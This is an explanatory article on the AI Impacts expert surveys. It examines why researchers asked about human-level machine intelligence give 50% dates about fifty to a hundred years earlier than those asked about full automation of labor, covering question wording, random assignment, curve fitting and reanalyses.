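# Framing effects in expert surveys on when human-level machine intelligence arrives

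## The surveys and the two questions they ask

In December 2024, a large survey asked artificial intelligence (AI) researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. The survey asked other researchers, picked at random, when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined answers reached 50% only in 2098, 56 years later.

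AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues how soon machines will match people, how fast progress will be on the way there, and how good or bad the results may be. Grace (2025) reports in *FAQ*, a set of answers to common questions about the survey's method, that the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

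The question about tasks concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the question about occupations concerns full automation of labor (FAOL). The gap is the number of years between their 50% dates, and it has been more than fifty years in every round. In their journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), survey organizers Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what accounts for it.

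### Who answers

AI researchers publish much of their best work at a few peer-reviewed conferences, so recent conference authors make a serviceable list of experts. For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) invited 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at either of two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. The 2022 survey used the same two conferences. In 2023 the team added three more (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, which increased the number of people invited to around 20,000.

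| Round | When researchers answered | Venues | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May to June 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% |

For the 2024 survey, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, which gives the 10% response rate, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 for the analysis. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old, so the 2042 estimate reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024. On its website, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts describes this round as the largest survey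 of AI researchers at the time, but its own list of past rounds gives 2,778 respondents for 2023.

The surveys had response rates of 10% to 21%. Grace and colleagues compare theirs with an analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median rate of 26% but led them to expect a rate nearer 10% for a mailing as large as the 2023 one. A low rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from the people who don't. To limit this bias, the team pays respondents, sends reminders, and keeps the invitation vague (in 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress"). Still, researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate in 2023, Grace reports, and as a group they expect HLMI sooner, so a balanced sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

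Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems publish less at these venues than they used to, and the 2024 team thinks its sample probably underweights them, according to Portfolio. The move from two venues to six seems to have mattered less. In 2023, the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

### What each question says

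AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from round to round so that it can compare answers over time. The questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the full wording.

HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Directly after this definition, respondents are told to "[i]gnore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as "being accepted as a jury member", and to "[t]hink feasibility, not adoption." They must also assume "that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so they should not forecast a later date because a war or some other disaster might halt research.

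The questionnaire defines full automation of labor (FAOL) in two steps. First, an occupation "becomes fully automatable" once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Several questions later, the questionnaire defines FAOL as the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" and do so "better and more cheaply than human workers".

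Two of the three instructions appear with both questions. In the FAOL block, respondents are told to set aside aspects of occupations in which being human is itself an advantage, with the same jury example, and to think of feasibility rather than adoption. The point about feasibility is repeated just before the FAOL question itself. The instruction to leave out the chance that scientific research stalls appears only with HLMI, and Grace and colleagues list this among the differences that might have mattered.

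Both questions concern feasibility, meaning that someone could build the machine, rather than adoption, meaning that employers actually use it in place of people. On the survey's definition, truck driving becomes fully automatable when a machine could do the whole job better than a driver and at lower cost, even if the law still requires a person in the cab and every haulage firm keeps its staff for another thirty years. Because cost counts, a robot that outperforms every surgeon at ten times the price satisfies neither definition.

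The HLMI and FAOL questions use the word "feasibility" without defining it, so respondents must decide for themselves how much building, testing and manufacturing it leaves out. The 2023 survey gives a definition only for a separate set of questions on 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. It counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it in less than a year, should it choose to. The 2022 questionnaire has the same rule, also only for the narrow tasks, several pages after the HLMI and FAOL questions.

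The two questions also use slightly different verbs. The HLMI question is about the probability of HLMI "existing", while one version of the FAOL question is about how likely it is that full automation of labor "will happen". Both are defined in terms of what machines could do, but someone reading quickly might think the second is about people losing their jobs.

The survey's designers intended the occupations question as another way to elicit the same forecast. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues describe three sets of questions that elicit HLMI predictions "by different framings". One set asks about HLMI directly, one asks about it through occupations, and one asks about recent progress, from which the team can extrapolate. They call the FAOL question "logically similar" to the HLMI question. The 2022 questionnaire puts the FAOL block under the heading "HLMI via jobs".

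### One respondent's path

Respondents to the 2022 survey, such as researchers with a recent ICML paper, first read a welcome page. It tells them that the survey will take about 15 minutes, that many of the questions involve substantial uncertainty, and that they should give their current best guesses. The first of the survey's seven parts contains either the HLMI questions or the FAOL questions, so respondents see one set or the other before anything else in the survey could suggest a date.

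The survey software makes two random draws for each researcher, one to choose the milestone (HLMI or FAOL) and one to choose the question form. In the fixed-probabilities form, the researcher estimates how many years will pass before the milestone is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years form, the researcher estimates how likely the milestone is by each of three points in the future. Both forms produce three pairs of a year and a probability. About half of the respondents get each form, and they keep it for the whole survey because switching would be confusing.

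If the first draw gives HLMI, the researcher reads the definition, the two instructions and the assumption about science, then fills in three blanks. In the fixed-years form, the blanks are for 10, 20 and 40 years from now. The first part ends with two optional boxes for comments on how the researcher interpreted the question and which considerations were important.

Researchers randomly assigned to the FAOL question first answer questions about particular occupations. After reading the definition of an automatable occupation, they fill in three blanks for each of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then name an existing occupation that they think will be among the last to become fully automatable, and give three more numbers for it. The definition of full automation of labor appears after that, with its own three blanks. These researchers have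 therefore entered fifteen numbers before they forecast FAOL, while the HLMI group enters nothing before its forecast. The discussion of causes considers whether the earlier questions push the FAOL date later.

The two blocks also differ in smaller ways. The last date in the fixed-years form is 50 years away for FAOL and 40 for HLMI. In the fixed-probabilities form, the FAOL block describes the percentages in words (a "small chance", an even chance, a "high chance"), while the HLMI block gives only the percentages.

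In the first part of the questionnaire, no one is asked for both dates. The second and third parts, on whether progress would explode after HLMI and whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, both open with the HLMI definition, so the FAOL group sees it only after giving their forecasts.

### Why the random draw matters

Surveys often disagree because they reach different people. If one team had asked roboticists about occupations in 2022 and another had asked machine-learning researchers about tasks in 2023, a fifty-year gap between their forecasts could come from the profession, the year, the question or some mixture. ESPAI rules out most of these explanations by assigning questions at random. A researcher who thinks human-level machines are two centuries off is as likely to be assigned to the FAOL group as one who expects them within ten years. Each group should therefore hold the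 same views on average, apart from chance differences that tend to shrink as the groups grow.

In 2023, the HLMI forecast was based on answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecast on answers from 774. The uneven split makes the FAOL estimate less precise than the HLMI estimate, but it doesn't bias the comparison.

Random assignment also greatly weakens the objection about response rates, at least as it applies to the gap. People who ignore the invitation do so before the groups are assigned, so their views are missing from both groups alike. Their absence may make both dates too early or too late, but it can't explain why the two groups' dates are half a century apart, since both groups were drawn from the people who did reply. The non-respondents might still have shown a wider or narrower gap if they had taken part.

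People who leave after random assignment are a bigger concern. Grace estimates that around 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, and someone who sees a grid of twelve blanks may be quicker to leave than someone who sees three. Skipped questions are a smaller problem, since in 2023 at least 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. The most skipped question, about the number of years until AI researchers are automatable, belongs to the FAOL block. These losses could make the two groups slightly different. But they could explain the whole gap only if the people who gave up on the FAOL block expected human-level machines far sooner than those who stayed, and there is no obvious reason why people who are impatient with a form would expect that. Dropping out later in the survey, as about a quarter of respondents did in 2022, has little effect here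 because the forecast comes first.

The survey also controls for whether a question uses fixed years or fixed probabilities. Fixed-years questions produce later dates, but the software assigns the form at random, independently of the choice between HLMI and FAOL, so both groups contain about the same share of each form.

Chance aside, the gap between the groups comes from differences in the question and its setting: the word "task" or "occupation", the missing line about science, the grid of jobs that comes first, and the different final year. The random draw assigns all of these together, so comparing the groups can't show which of them caused the gap. Nor can it show, without further argument, that the gap is a framing effect, meaning a difference in answers that comes from how a question is put while the thing it asks about stays the same. The team's standard check for such effects is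 to put variants of a question to random subsets of respondents. Grace writes that the team found in the early rounds that answers were sensitive to the choice of variant, and kept including every variant in the later ones.

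## The gap in four surveys and how the median years are calculated

The table gives, for each round of ESPAI, the year in which the aggregate forecasts for HLMI and FAOL reach 50%. An aggregate forecast is a single probability curve that the team builds from all of a group's answers. The dates for the first three rounds come from the papers by Grace and colleagues, and Portfolio reports the dates for the 2024 round. The last column divides the wait for FAOL by the wait for HLMI, counting both from the year of the survey.

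| Round | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap in years | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap peaked at 104 years in 2022 and fell to 56 in 2024, its lowest level in the four surveys. Between 2016 and 2024, the wait for HLMI dropped by 60%, from 45 years to 18, while the wait for FAOL dropped by 39%, from 122 years to 74. The gap in years therefore shrank over that period, but the wait for FAOL grew from 2.7 times the wait for HLMI to 4.1 times.

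The HLMI and FAOL medians haven't moved together, either. The HLMI median barely changed between 2016 and 2022, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used a somewhat different definition, also gave 2060. Over the same six years, the FAOL median rose by about 25 years. Then, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the HLMI median fell by 13 years and the FAOL median by 48.

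Those last two shifts are unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers to the fixed-probabilities questions with Yuen's test, which sets aside the most extreme answers before comparing averages. The p-values were 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for FAOL. Forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks in both surveys moved far less. Their 50% dates became one year earlier on average, though 11 of them became later.

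Published figures for the same round sometimes differ by a year or two. The team first reported the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, which Portfolio still uses. The next paper gave 2060 because Grace and colleagues had changed their code slightly and improved the data cleaning. For FAOL in the 2016 survey, the original paper by Grace and colleagues gave a wait of 122 years, which is 2138 counted from the survey or 2139 counted from the paper's publication. The 2025 journal paper gives 2136. None of these choices changes the gap by more than two years.

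In the 2023 survey, the HLMI curve reaches 10% in 2027 (down from 2029 in the previous year's survey) and the FAOL curve reaches it in 2037, so the two forecasts are only ten years apart at that level.

The ESPAI team also asks researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area has covered since they started working in it, then projects that rate forward to estimate a date. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 years from the FAOL question. The projection is crude because it ignores acceleration and treats each area separately, so it is only weak evidence that the FAOL figure is the outlier.

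### From three answers to one year

A respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability don't cover the years in between or after, so the team fits a smooth curve to the pairs to complete the forecast.

It uses the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Every gamma curve starts at 0% today, rises, and flattens out as it approaches 100%. Two numbers determine it: a shape, which controls whether the probability builds up early or late, and a scale, which stretches the curve over a shorter or longer period. The software looks for the shape and scale that make this sum as small as possible:

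(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁ is the respondent's first probability, t₁ is the number of years that goes with it, and F(t₁) is the height of the curve at t₁. The other two terms are the same but use the second and third answers.

Once everyone has a curve, the team averages them. For each future year t, it adds up the heights of all n curves and divides by n:

A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

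The result, A, is the aggregate forecast, and the published date is the year in which A reaches 50%.

Suppose only three researchers took part. Ana thinks the milestone is 50% likely by 2035 and 90% likely by 2060. Ben gives it 50% by 2055 and 55% by 2060. Chen gives it 5% by 2060 and doesn't reach 50% until 2200. The average probability for 2060 is (90 + 55 + 5) / 3 = 50%, so the aggregate date is 2060. That is 5 years later than the median of the three researchers' own 50% years (2055) and 37 years earlier than their mean (2097).

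Averaging probabilities limits how much one person can change the result. If Chen decided that the milestone would take a million years, the average probability for 2060 would fall from 50% to about 48%, and the aggregate date would move slightly later. But the average of the three 50% years would rise to more than 300,000 years from now.

Some respondents do give answers like that. Adamczewski (2024) tabulated the individual answers from the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among FAOL respondents given the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer for the 50% date was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years.

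The protection works less well against a large group of sceptics. If 30% of respondents give a milestone no chance by some year, the other 70% must give it an average probability of about 71% for the aggregate to reach 50%. The aggregate date can then be far from what most people in either group believe.

### Dates beyond the last question

In October 2023, FAOL respondents with the fixed-years form gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead (2033, 2043 and 2073). The published 50% date for FAOL is 2116, 43 years after the last date on the form. For the roughly half of the group who received this form, the probability for 2116 is therefore extrapolated from a fitted curve. In the 2022 round, the published date was 2164, 92 years after the last date on the form, 2072.

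Respondents with the fixed-probabilities form don't have this problem, since they write down a 50% year themselves.

Adamczewski's tables for the fixed-years form show an average probability of HLMI of 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40 years. A straight line between those averages crosses 50% at about 35 years, and the team's fitted curves cross it at 34, so the curves are only interpolating between answers. For FAOL, the average was 24.7% at 50 years, so estimating when it reaches 50% requires an assumption about what people think of later years, which they weren't asked about.

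To see how much the assumption can matter, suppose a researcher gives FAOL a 4% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 years and 30% within 50 years. A gamma curve that fits all three points almost exactly reaches 50% after about 84 years.

Other standard curves fit these answers about as well. One is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of components:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

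For the curve to be at 10% after 20 years and 30% after 50, k has to be about 1.33 and λ about 108 years. It then reaches 50% after about 82 years. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, can pass through the same two points, but it reaches 50% after about 94 years.

At ten years the Weibull curve is at 4% and the log-normal curve at 3%, so the researcher's remaining answer hardly helps to choose between them. The same three answers can therefore yield dates twelve years apart. The choice of curve matters even more further out, as the Weibull curve reaches 90% after about 203 years and the log-normal curve after about 445.

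This researcher's answers give the software some information for fitting a curve, but at least 15% of the FAOL respondents with the fixed-years form wrote 0% even for 50 years ahead. A curve that reaches 50% in 2150 can fit a row of zeros about as well as one that reaches 50% in the year 5000, so the person's answers provide no basis for choosing between them.

### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

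In 2023, answers to the fixed-probabilities form implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while answers to the fixed-years form implied a 50% chance within 34. Grace and colleagues saw the same pattern in earlier rounds. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives a combined figure of 24 years.

The individual answers show this doubling without any curve fitting. With fixed probabilities, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance. With fixed years, the median answers were a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40. For FAOL, the two forms can be compared only at the 10% level, where the median was 40 years with fixed probabilities and 50 years with fixed years.

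Random assignment rules out this effect as a cause of the gap, but comparing the two shows how large the gap is. Among HLMI respondents, switching from fixed probabilities to fixed years moves the median 50% date from 20 years away to 40, while switching from HLMI to FAOL within the fixed-probabilities form moves it from 20 to 70. For another comparison, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, which Grace and colleagues report as a notable demographic difference.

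The fixed-years form also allows a comparison between the milestones that involves no curves and no dates beyond the form. Both groups gave probabilities for 10 and 20 years ahead:

| Years ahead | HLMI, mean | FAOL, mean | HLMI, median | FAOL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.0% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 | 34.7% | 12.3% | 30% | 2% |

On average, researchers assigned about three times as much probability to HLMI as other researchers assigned to FAOL by the same year. The gap was already present in the answers before the team processed them.

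### How widely individuals differ

Researchers within each group also disagree by decades. In the fixed-probabilities form, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance ran from 7 to 50 years for HLMI and from 20 to 200 years for FAOL. About one in seven FAOL respondents gave a date as early as the typical HLMI respondent. Still, at least 85% of HLMI respondents gave an earlier date than the FAOL median, so the gap can't be due to a few extreme answers.

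The team's charts surround each aggregate curve with a narrow band, the 95% confidence interval. The band shows how precisely the survey has measured the average curve, and it narrows as more people take part, however much they disagree. A casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski notes that a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

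He also found that opinion on FAOL splits into two camps. The probabilities that the fitted curves give for 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. HLMI answers also spread widely but never divide in this way. The FAOL aggregate therefore reaches 50% around the time the two camps balance, when comparatively few individual curves are near 50%. Some of the clustering may be an artefact, because both years fall after the last year in the fixed-years form and many of the curves are extrapolations by then.

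When respondents disagree widely, their average curve is flatter, so a small change in their answers moves the year it reaches 50% by more. When Adamczewski reran the team's method on the 2023 data, the HLMI curve rose from 20% to 50% in 16 years, between 2031 and 2047. The FAOL curve took 59 years to rise the same amount, from 2051 to 2110. If everyone in both groups gave probabilities five percentage points higher, the HLMI curve would reach 50% about three years earlier and the FAOL curve about ten years earlier.

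This helps to explain the 48-year fall in the FAOL date between 2022 and 2023. The fall was 3.7 times as large as the one for HLMI, and on the 2023 curves the probability of FAOL takes 3.7 times as long as that of HLMI to rise from 20% to 50%. The exact match is probably not reliable evidence, since the 2022 curves had different slopes, but a similar change of opinion in both groups could have moved the two dates by very different amounts. The slower rise for FAOL also explains why a recalculation can shift its date from 2116 to 2110 and leave the HLMI date at 2047.

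### Single occupations and single tasks

Respondents expected most of the occupations they were asked about to become automatable long before FAOL. In the 2016 survey, the aggregate dates were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons, according to Grace and colleagues. All three are at least 85 years before that survey's date for FAOL.

In 2022 and 2023, researchers gave later dates for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon than in 2016, but an earlier date for AI researcher. All four dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The date for AI researcher moved by more than the 13 years for HLMI but less than the 48 years for FAOL. Grace and colleagues plot truck driver and retail salesperson with the nearer milestones, on an axis marked from 2025 to 2035, and surgeon and AI researcher with HLMI and FAOL, on an axis marked from 2050 to 2150.

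The form of the question matters a lot even for retail sales, a job that researchers expect machines to manage fairly soon. Adamczewski found that respondents who were asked for the probability that machines could do this job by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among respondents who were instead given fixed probabilities and asked for years, about 85% put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier. Answers to the fixed-years question about 2043 also varied widely, with the middle half running from 30% to 90%.

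The team sorted the occupations that respondents in 2023 thought likely to be among the last to be automated into standard job families. Computer and mathematical work got the most answers (91), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners and technical staff (56). Management got 49, and the arts, entertainment and media got 39. AI researchers often think that jobs close to their own will be automated last.

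Forecasts for narrow tasks suggest instead that the HLMI dates may be too early. In 2023, the aggregate forecast gave machines a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. But the forecast for HLMI, which covers every task, reached 50% in 24 years. A single task shouldn't take longer than all tasks together. The two forecasts may still be consistent, because human workers haven't solved these problems either, so machines could outdo people at every task and still fail at this one. The difference is also small, and only around 250 people answered each task question. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that the HLMI date is right and the FAOL date is wrong.

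### What changes with another curve or another average

The gamma curve has two adjustable numbers but must fit three answers, so it often misses at least one of them. Adamczewski found that most fits were acceptable but more than 15% were extremely poor. In one of his examples, a researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%.

He blames the use of squared error to choose the curve, because it penalizes a miss of five percentage points equally near 99% and near 50%. In terms of odds, though, moving from 94% to 99% is a much bigger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%. The software can therefore choose a curve that matches two answers closely but barely reflects the third.

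To see whether this affected the results, he tried a different rule, called log loss, that penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also tried other families of curves, including the Weibull, and flexible curves of his own design that always pass exactly through all three answers. None of these changes moved the aggregate forecast much. He says he doesn't fully understand why the poor fits have so little effect, though he thinks the large majority of decent ones may explain it. Exact fits still don't solve the problem with the fixed-years form, because a curve that passes through someone's answer for 2073 gives only a guess at what they think about 2116.

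The averaging rule makes more difference. Adamczewski replaced the mean of the individual curves with their median, which for each year is the probability that half of the curves exceed. The median starts below the mean and later rises above it, because a few researchers who expect the milestone very soon raise the mean in early years, and a few who expect it after many centuries or never lower the mean in later years.

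He considered one other rule, the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If two researchers answer 1% and 10%, and the lower answer then drops to 0.1%, their ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% or 100% can decide the result for the whole group, and ESPAI has many such answers. Capping extreme answers makes the rule usable, but the choice of cap is arbitrary. With caps at about 10% and 90%, the rule gives roughly the same results as the team's ordinary average, which suggests that extreme views have little effect on that average.

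The mean also distorts the gap, making it look smaller at low probabilities and larger at high ones. These are the dates for 2023 under the team's method, with the published dates for 10% and Adamczewski's rerun for the rest:

| Aggregate probability | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 | 63 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 |

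The median answers from the fixed-probabilities form are much steadier. For HLMI they were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. For FAOL they were 40, 70 and 100. The gap is 35 years at the first level and 50 at the other two. The gap of seven centuries at the 80% level and the small gap of ten years at the 10% level both come almost entirely from averaging and extrapolation. At the 10% level, a small number of FAOL respondents with very early dates raise the whole curve.

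At the 50% level, the gap appears under every method that keeps the two groups apart. It is 69 years in the published dates and 63 in Adamczewski's rerun of the same method. With median averaging and flexible curves, he reports median years very similar to the published ones. The median answers, with no curve fitted, still show a gap of 50 years. The team's processing might therefore account for 13 to 19 years of the 2023 gap, although the comparison isn't exact because the 50-year figure uses only one of the two question forms. In 2016, the median answers for FAOL before any fitting were 50, 100 and 200 years, so the curves didn't produce the long waits in that round either.

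Adamczewski's main forecast pools the two groups, so it has no gap. He treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question, resamples the FAOL answers so that both groups count equally, and takes the median of the flexible curves. The pooled forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Respondents still disagree widely. The middle half give probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

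Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. No second reanalysis supports his view. Ben Weinstein-Raun's December 2024 post on the AI Impacts blog, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, announces Adamczewski's report and its code.

The pooled range can't serve as a correction to either of the original dates, whether or not assessments should quote it. Its 2073 midpoint is 26 years after the published date for HLMI and 43 years before the one for FAOL. The pooled forecast gives only a 20% chance by 2048, while the researchers asked about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047.

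## Whether the two questions describe the same event

Adamczewski's pooled date of 2073 makes sense only if both groups of researchers were forecasting the same event. If the questions describe different events, researchers may expect machines to master every task decades before they master every job, which would fully explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues think the two events are at least close together. They reason that people might naturally see an occupation as a complex task, as a collection of tasks, or as something closely connected with one of these. Reaching HLMI would then "imply having already achieved FAOL, or suggest being close". The stronger claim, that HLMI guarantees FAOL, rests on three premises:

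1. An occupation is a set of tasks, or is itself one complex task.
2. Once HLMI arrives, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
3. Both questions concern feasibility, and both tell respondents to ignore the same things.

If all three are true, then once HLMI arrives, machines can also do every occupation better and more cheaply, which is FAOL. FAOL would therefore arrive no later than HLMI.

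### What this means for the probabilities

If rain always wets the pavement, a wet pavement must be at least as likely as rain. In the same way, if HLMI guarantees FAOL, then for any date:

P(FAOL) = P(HLMI) + P(FAOL without HLMI)

The last term is the probability that machines can do every job but still fail at some task. It can't be negative, so FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. The FAOL forecast must therefore reach 10%, 50% and every other probability no later than the HLMI forecast.

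The 2023 forecasts break this rule by a wide margin. In Adamczewski's rerun of the team's method, the probability of FAOL is still below 20% in 2047, when the probability of HLMI reaches 50%. The earlier rounds break the rule too, even at the 10% level. According to Grace and colleagues, the 2016 survey forecast a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and of FAOL by 2036, and in the 2022 survey the years were 2029 and 2050.

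This does not mean that any respondent held contradictory views. Suppose Dana is asked about HLMI and gives it a 50% chance by 2047, while Emil is asked about FAOL and gives it 15% by the same year. If asked the other question, Dana might give FAOL 60%, and Emil might give HLMI 10%. Each of them would be consistent, but the two answers they actually gave make HLMI more likely than FAOL, which breaks the rule.

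With two people, that could easily happen by luck. It is a poor explanation for two large groups formed at random. Imagine that every researcher had received both questions and had answered each exactly as they would have answered it alone. For 2047, the average probability of FAOL would have been at least 30 percentage points below that of HLMI. One person's answers can differ by 100 points at most, so at least 30% of the researchers would have rated FAOL less likely than HLMI. (If they had seen the two questions together, many might have noticed and changed their answers.)

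The survey team checks for consistency within a single question. In 2023 it discarded 555 answers as "logically impossible" because the probability that a machine had reached a milestone fell in later years. It can't make a similar check between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), because no respondent forecasts both.

### Whether a job is more than its tasks

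The survey's wording is good evidence that its designers count jobs as tasks. In the FAOL definition, AI Impacts calls an occupation "the task". Its list of narrow tasks includes "[p]rovide phone banking services as well as human operators can", which is nearly a whole job, and AI Impacts adds that this "includes many one-off tasks". In 2022, respondents saw the list only after making their forecasts, so we can't use it to infer how they understood "task".

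If "task" is read broadly, working as a surgeon for a year is a task, and HLMI includes it by definition. Some readers of the survey read the word more narrowly, as something with clear instructions and a clear end, while a job also involves coordination, responsibility and judgement over long periods. The HLMI question doesn't define "task", so it doesn't rule this reading out.

A surgeon's tasks include reading scans, deciding whether to operate, cutting and stitching, reacting when an artery tears, and talking to the family afterwards. They also include coordinating this work, such as noticing when a new scan changes the plan for an operation. Machines that did every task except coordination better than she does wouldn't necessarily add up to a surgeon, but HLMI covers coordination too. Coordination would break the argument only if it were work that people do but that doesn't count as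 a task.

Responsibility is harder to put on the list because it depends partly on standing rather than skill. A patient may want a surgeon who can lose their licence if the operation goes wrong. If only a human can take that responsibility, being human is an intrinsic advantage, which both questions tell respondents to ignore, as they do with jury service. If a manufacturer or an insurer could take it instead, any remaining delay depends on hospitals and legislators and is therefore a delay in adoption.

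In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, the blogger thezvi says the contrast between the two dates "makes no sense", but could be explained if researchers expect people to bar AI from at least one job. The same answer applies here, because a ban would also limit only adoption.

Long-run judgement is a more serious difficulty. A surgeon learns over many years which patients do badly after a procedure, and an AI researcher may pursue an idea for five years before it works. Machines could plausibly beat people at every task that takes a day or a week well before they beat them at work that takes years. Someone who counts only short assignments as tasks could therefore expect FAOL much later than HLMI without being inconsistent. But the HLMI definition doesn't limit how long a task can take, so this person would be forecasting an easier milestone than the one in the question.

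The argument requires that no occupation be automated later than HLMI. Forecasts for single occupations suggest that the inconsistency extends beyond the last few jobs. In the 2023 aggregates that Grace and colleagues plot, surgeon and AI researcher both reached a 50% probability of automation later than HLMI reached 50%. In 2016, the date for surgeons was eight years before HLMI, as the argument requires. Retail salespeople have come before HLMI in all three rounds with published dates for them.

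### What "every task" covers

HLMI covers "all tasks, period", as thezvi puts it, including physical ones. The survey's own list of tasks includes folding laundry, assembling LEGO, running a five-kilometre race on two legs and, since 2023, wiring a new house. This makes a long delay between HLMI and FAOL harder to defend than if HLMI covered only mental work. In that case, a machine could out-think every surgeon and still be physically unable to operate.

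The word "occupation" might also cover more than today's jobs. AI Impacts calls truck drivers and surgeons "present-day occupations" when it asks about them, but it doesn't repeat the phrase in the definition of FAOL. A respondent might therefore include jobs that don't exist yet, and people may keep inventing new jobs as machines take over the old ones. This would make the two questions describe different events only if "every task" means today's tasks, because new jobs consist of tasks too.

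### Many machines, and the price of a whole job

Both definitions refer to "unaided machines", in the plural, and neither requires one system to do everything. Thousands of specialised machines could together satisfy the HLMI definition, each doing one task without human help.

That leaves a loophole in the argument, because machines can be cheaper than a person at every task and still cost more for the whole job. Suppose a shop pays a salesperson $120 a day for six tasks, or $20 per task. Machines can do each task for $15, or $90 in total, but the shop must also spend $40 a day on passing goods and information from one machine to the next. The salesperson avoids this expense because she remembers what the last customer asked for and walks to the shelf herself. The machines therefore cost $130 a day, $10 more than she does.

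The loophole is unlikely to last long. In this example, it closes once the machines' total cost falls by about 8%, which takes less than three years if costs fall by 3% a year. For it to last 69 years at that rate, the machines would have to cost about eight times the salesperson's wage at the start, despite being cheaper than her at every task.

The surgeon's job has the same loophole, but the savings on each task are likely to be larger because her time is expensive. Combining the tasks would have to cost a great deal to cancel out those savings.

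HLMI should also speed up the remaining engineering, because designing a better shop robot is one of the tasks that machines could then do better than people. thezvi asks what researchers think would happen in the two generations between their dates, while AI does AI research better and more cheaply than people. A long delay would require the remaining problems to stay hard even for machines that are better than people at every kind of research.

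### The missing line about science

The two questions differ slightly in what they exclude, because only the HLMI group had to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL forecasts may include futures with such a disruption, which would make them later.

The survey's averages show how likely a disruption would have to be to account for the difference. Let S be the probability that science continues without major disruption until a given date. The probability of FAOL must then be at least S times the probability of HLMI:

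P(FAOL) ≥ S × P(HLMI, if science continues)

For 20 years ahead, the 2023 averages were 12.3% for FAOL and 34.7% for HLMI, so S can be at most 12.3 / 34.7, or about 35%. The 10-year averages put the limit at 33%. Researchers would have to expect roughly a two-in-three chance of a disaster that halts science by 2033, and hardly any further risk in the following decade.

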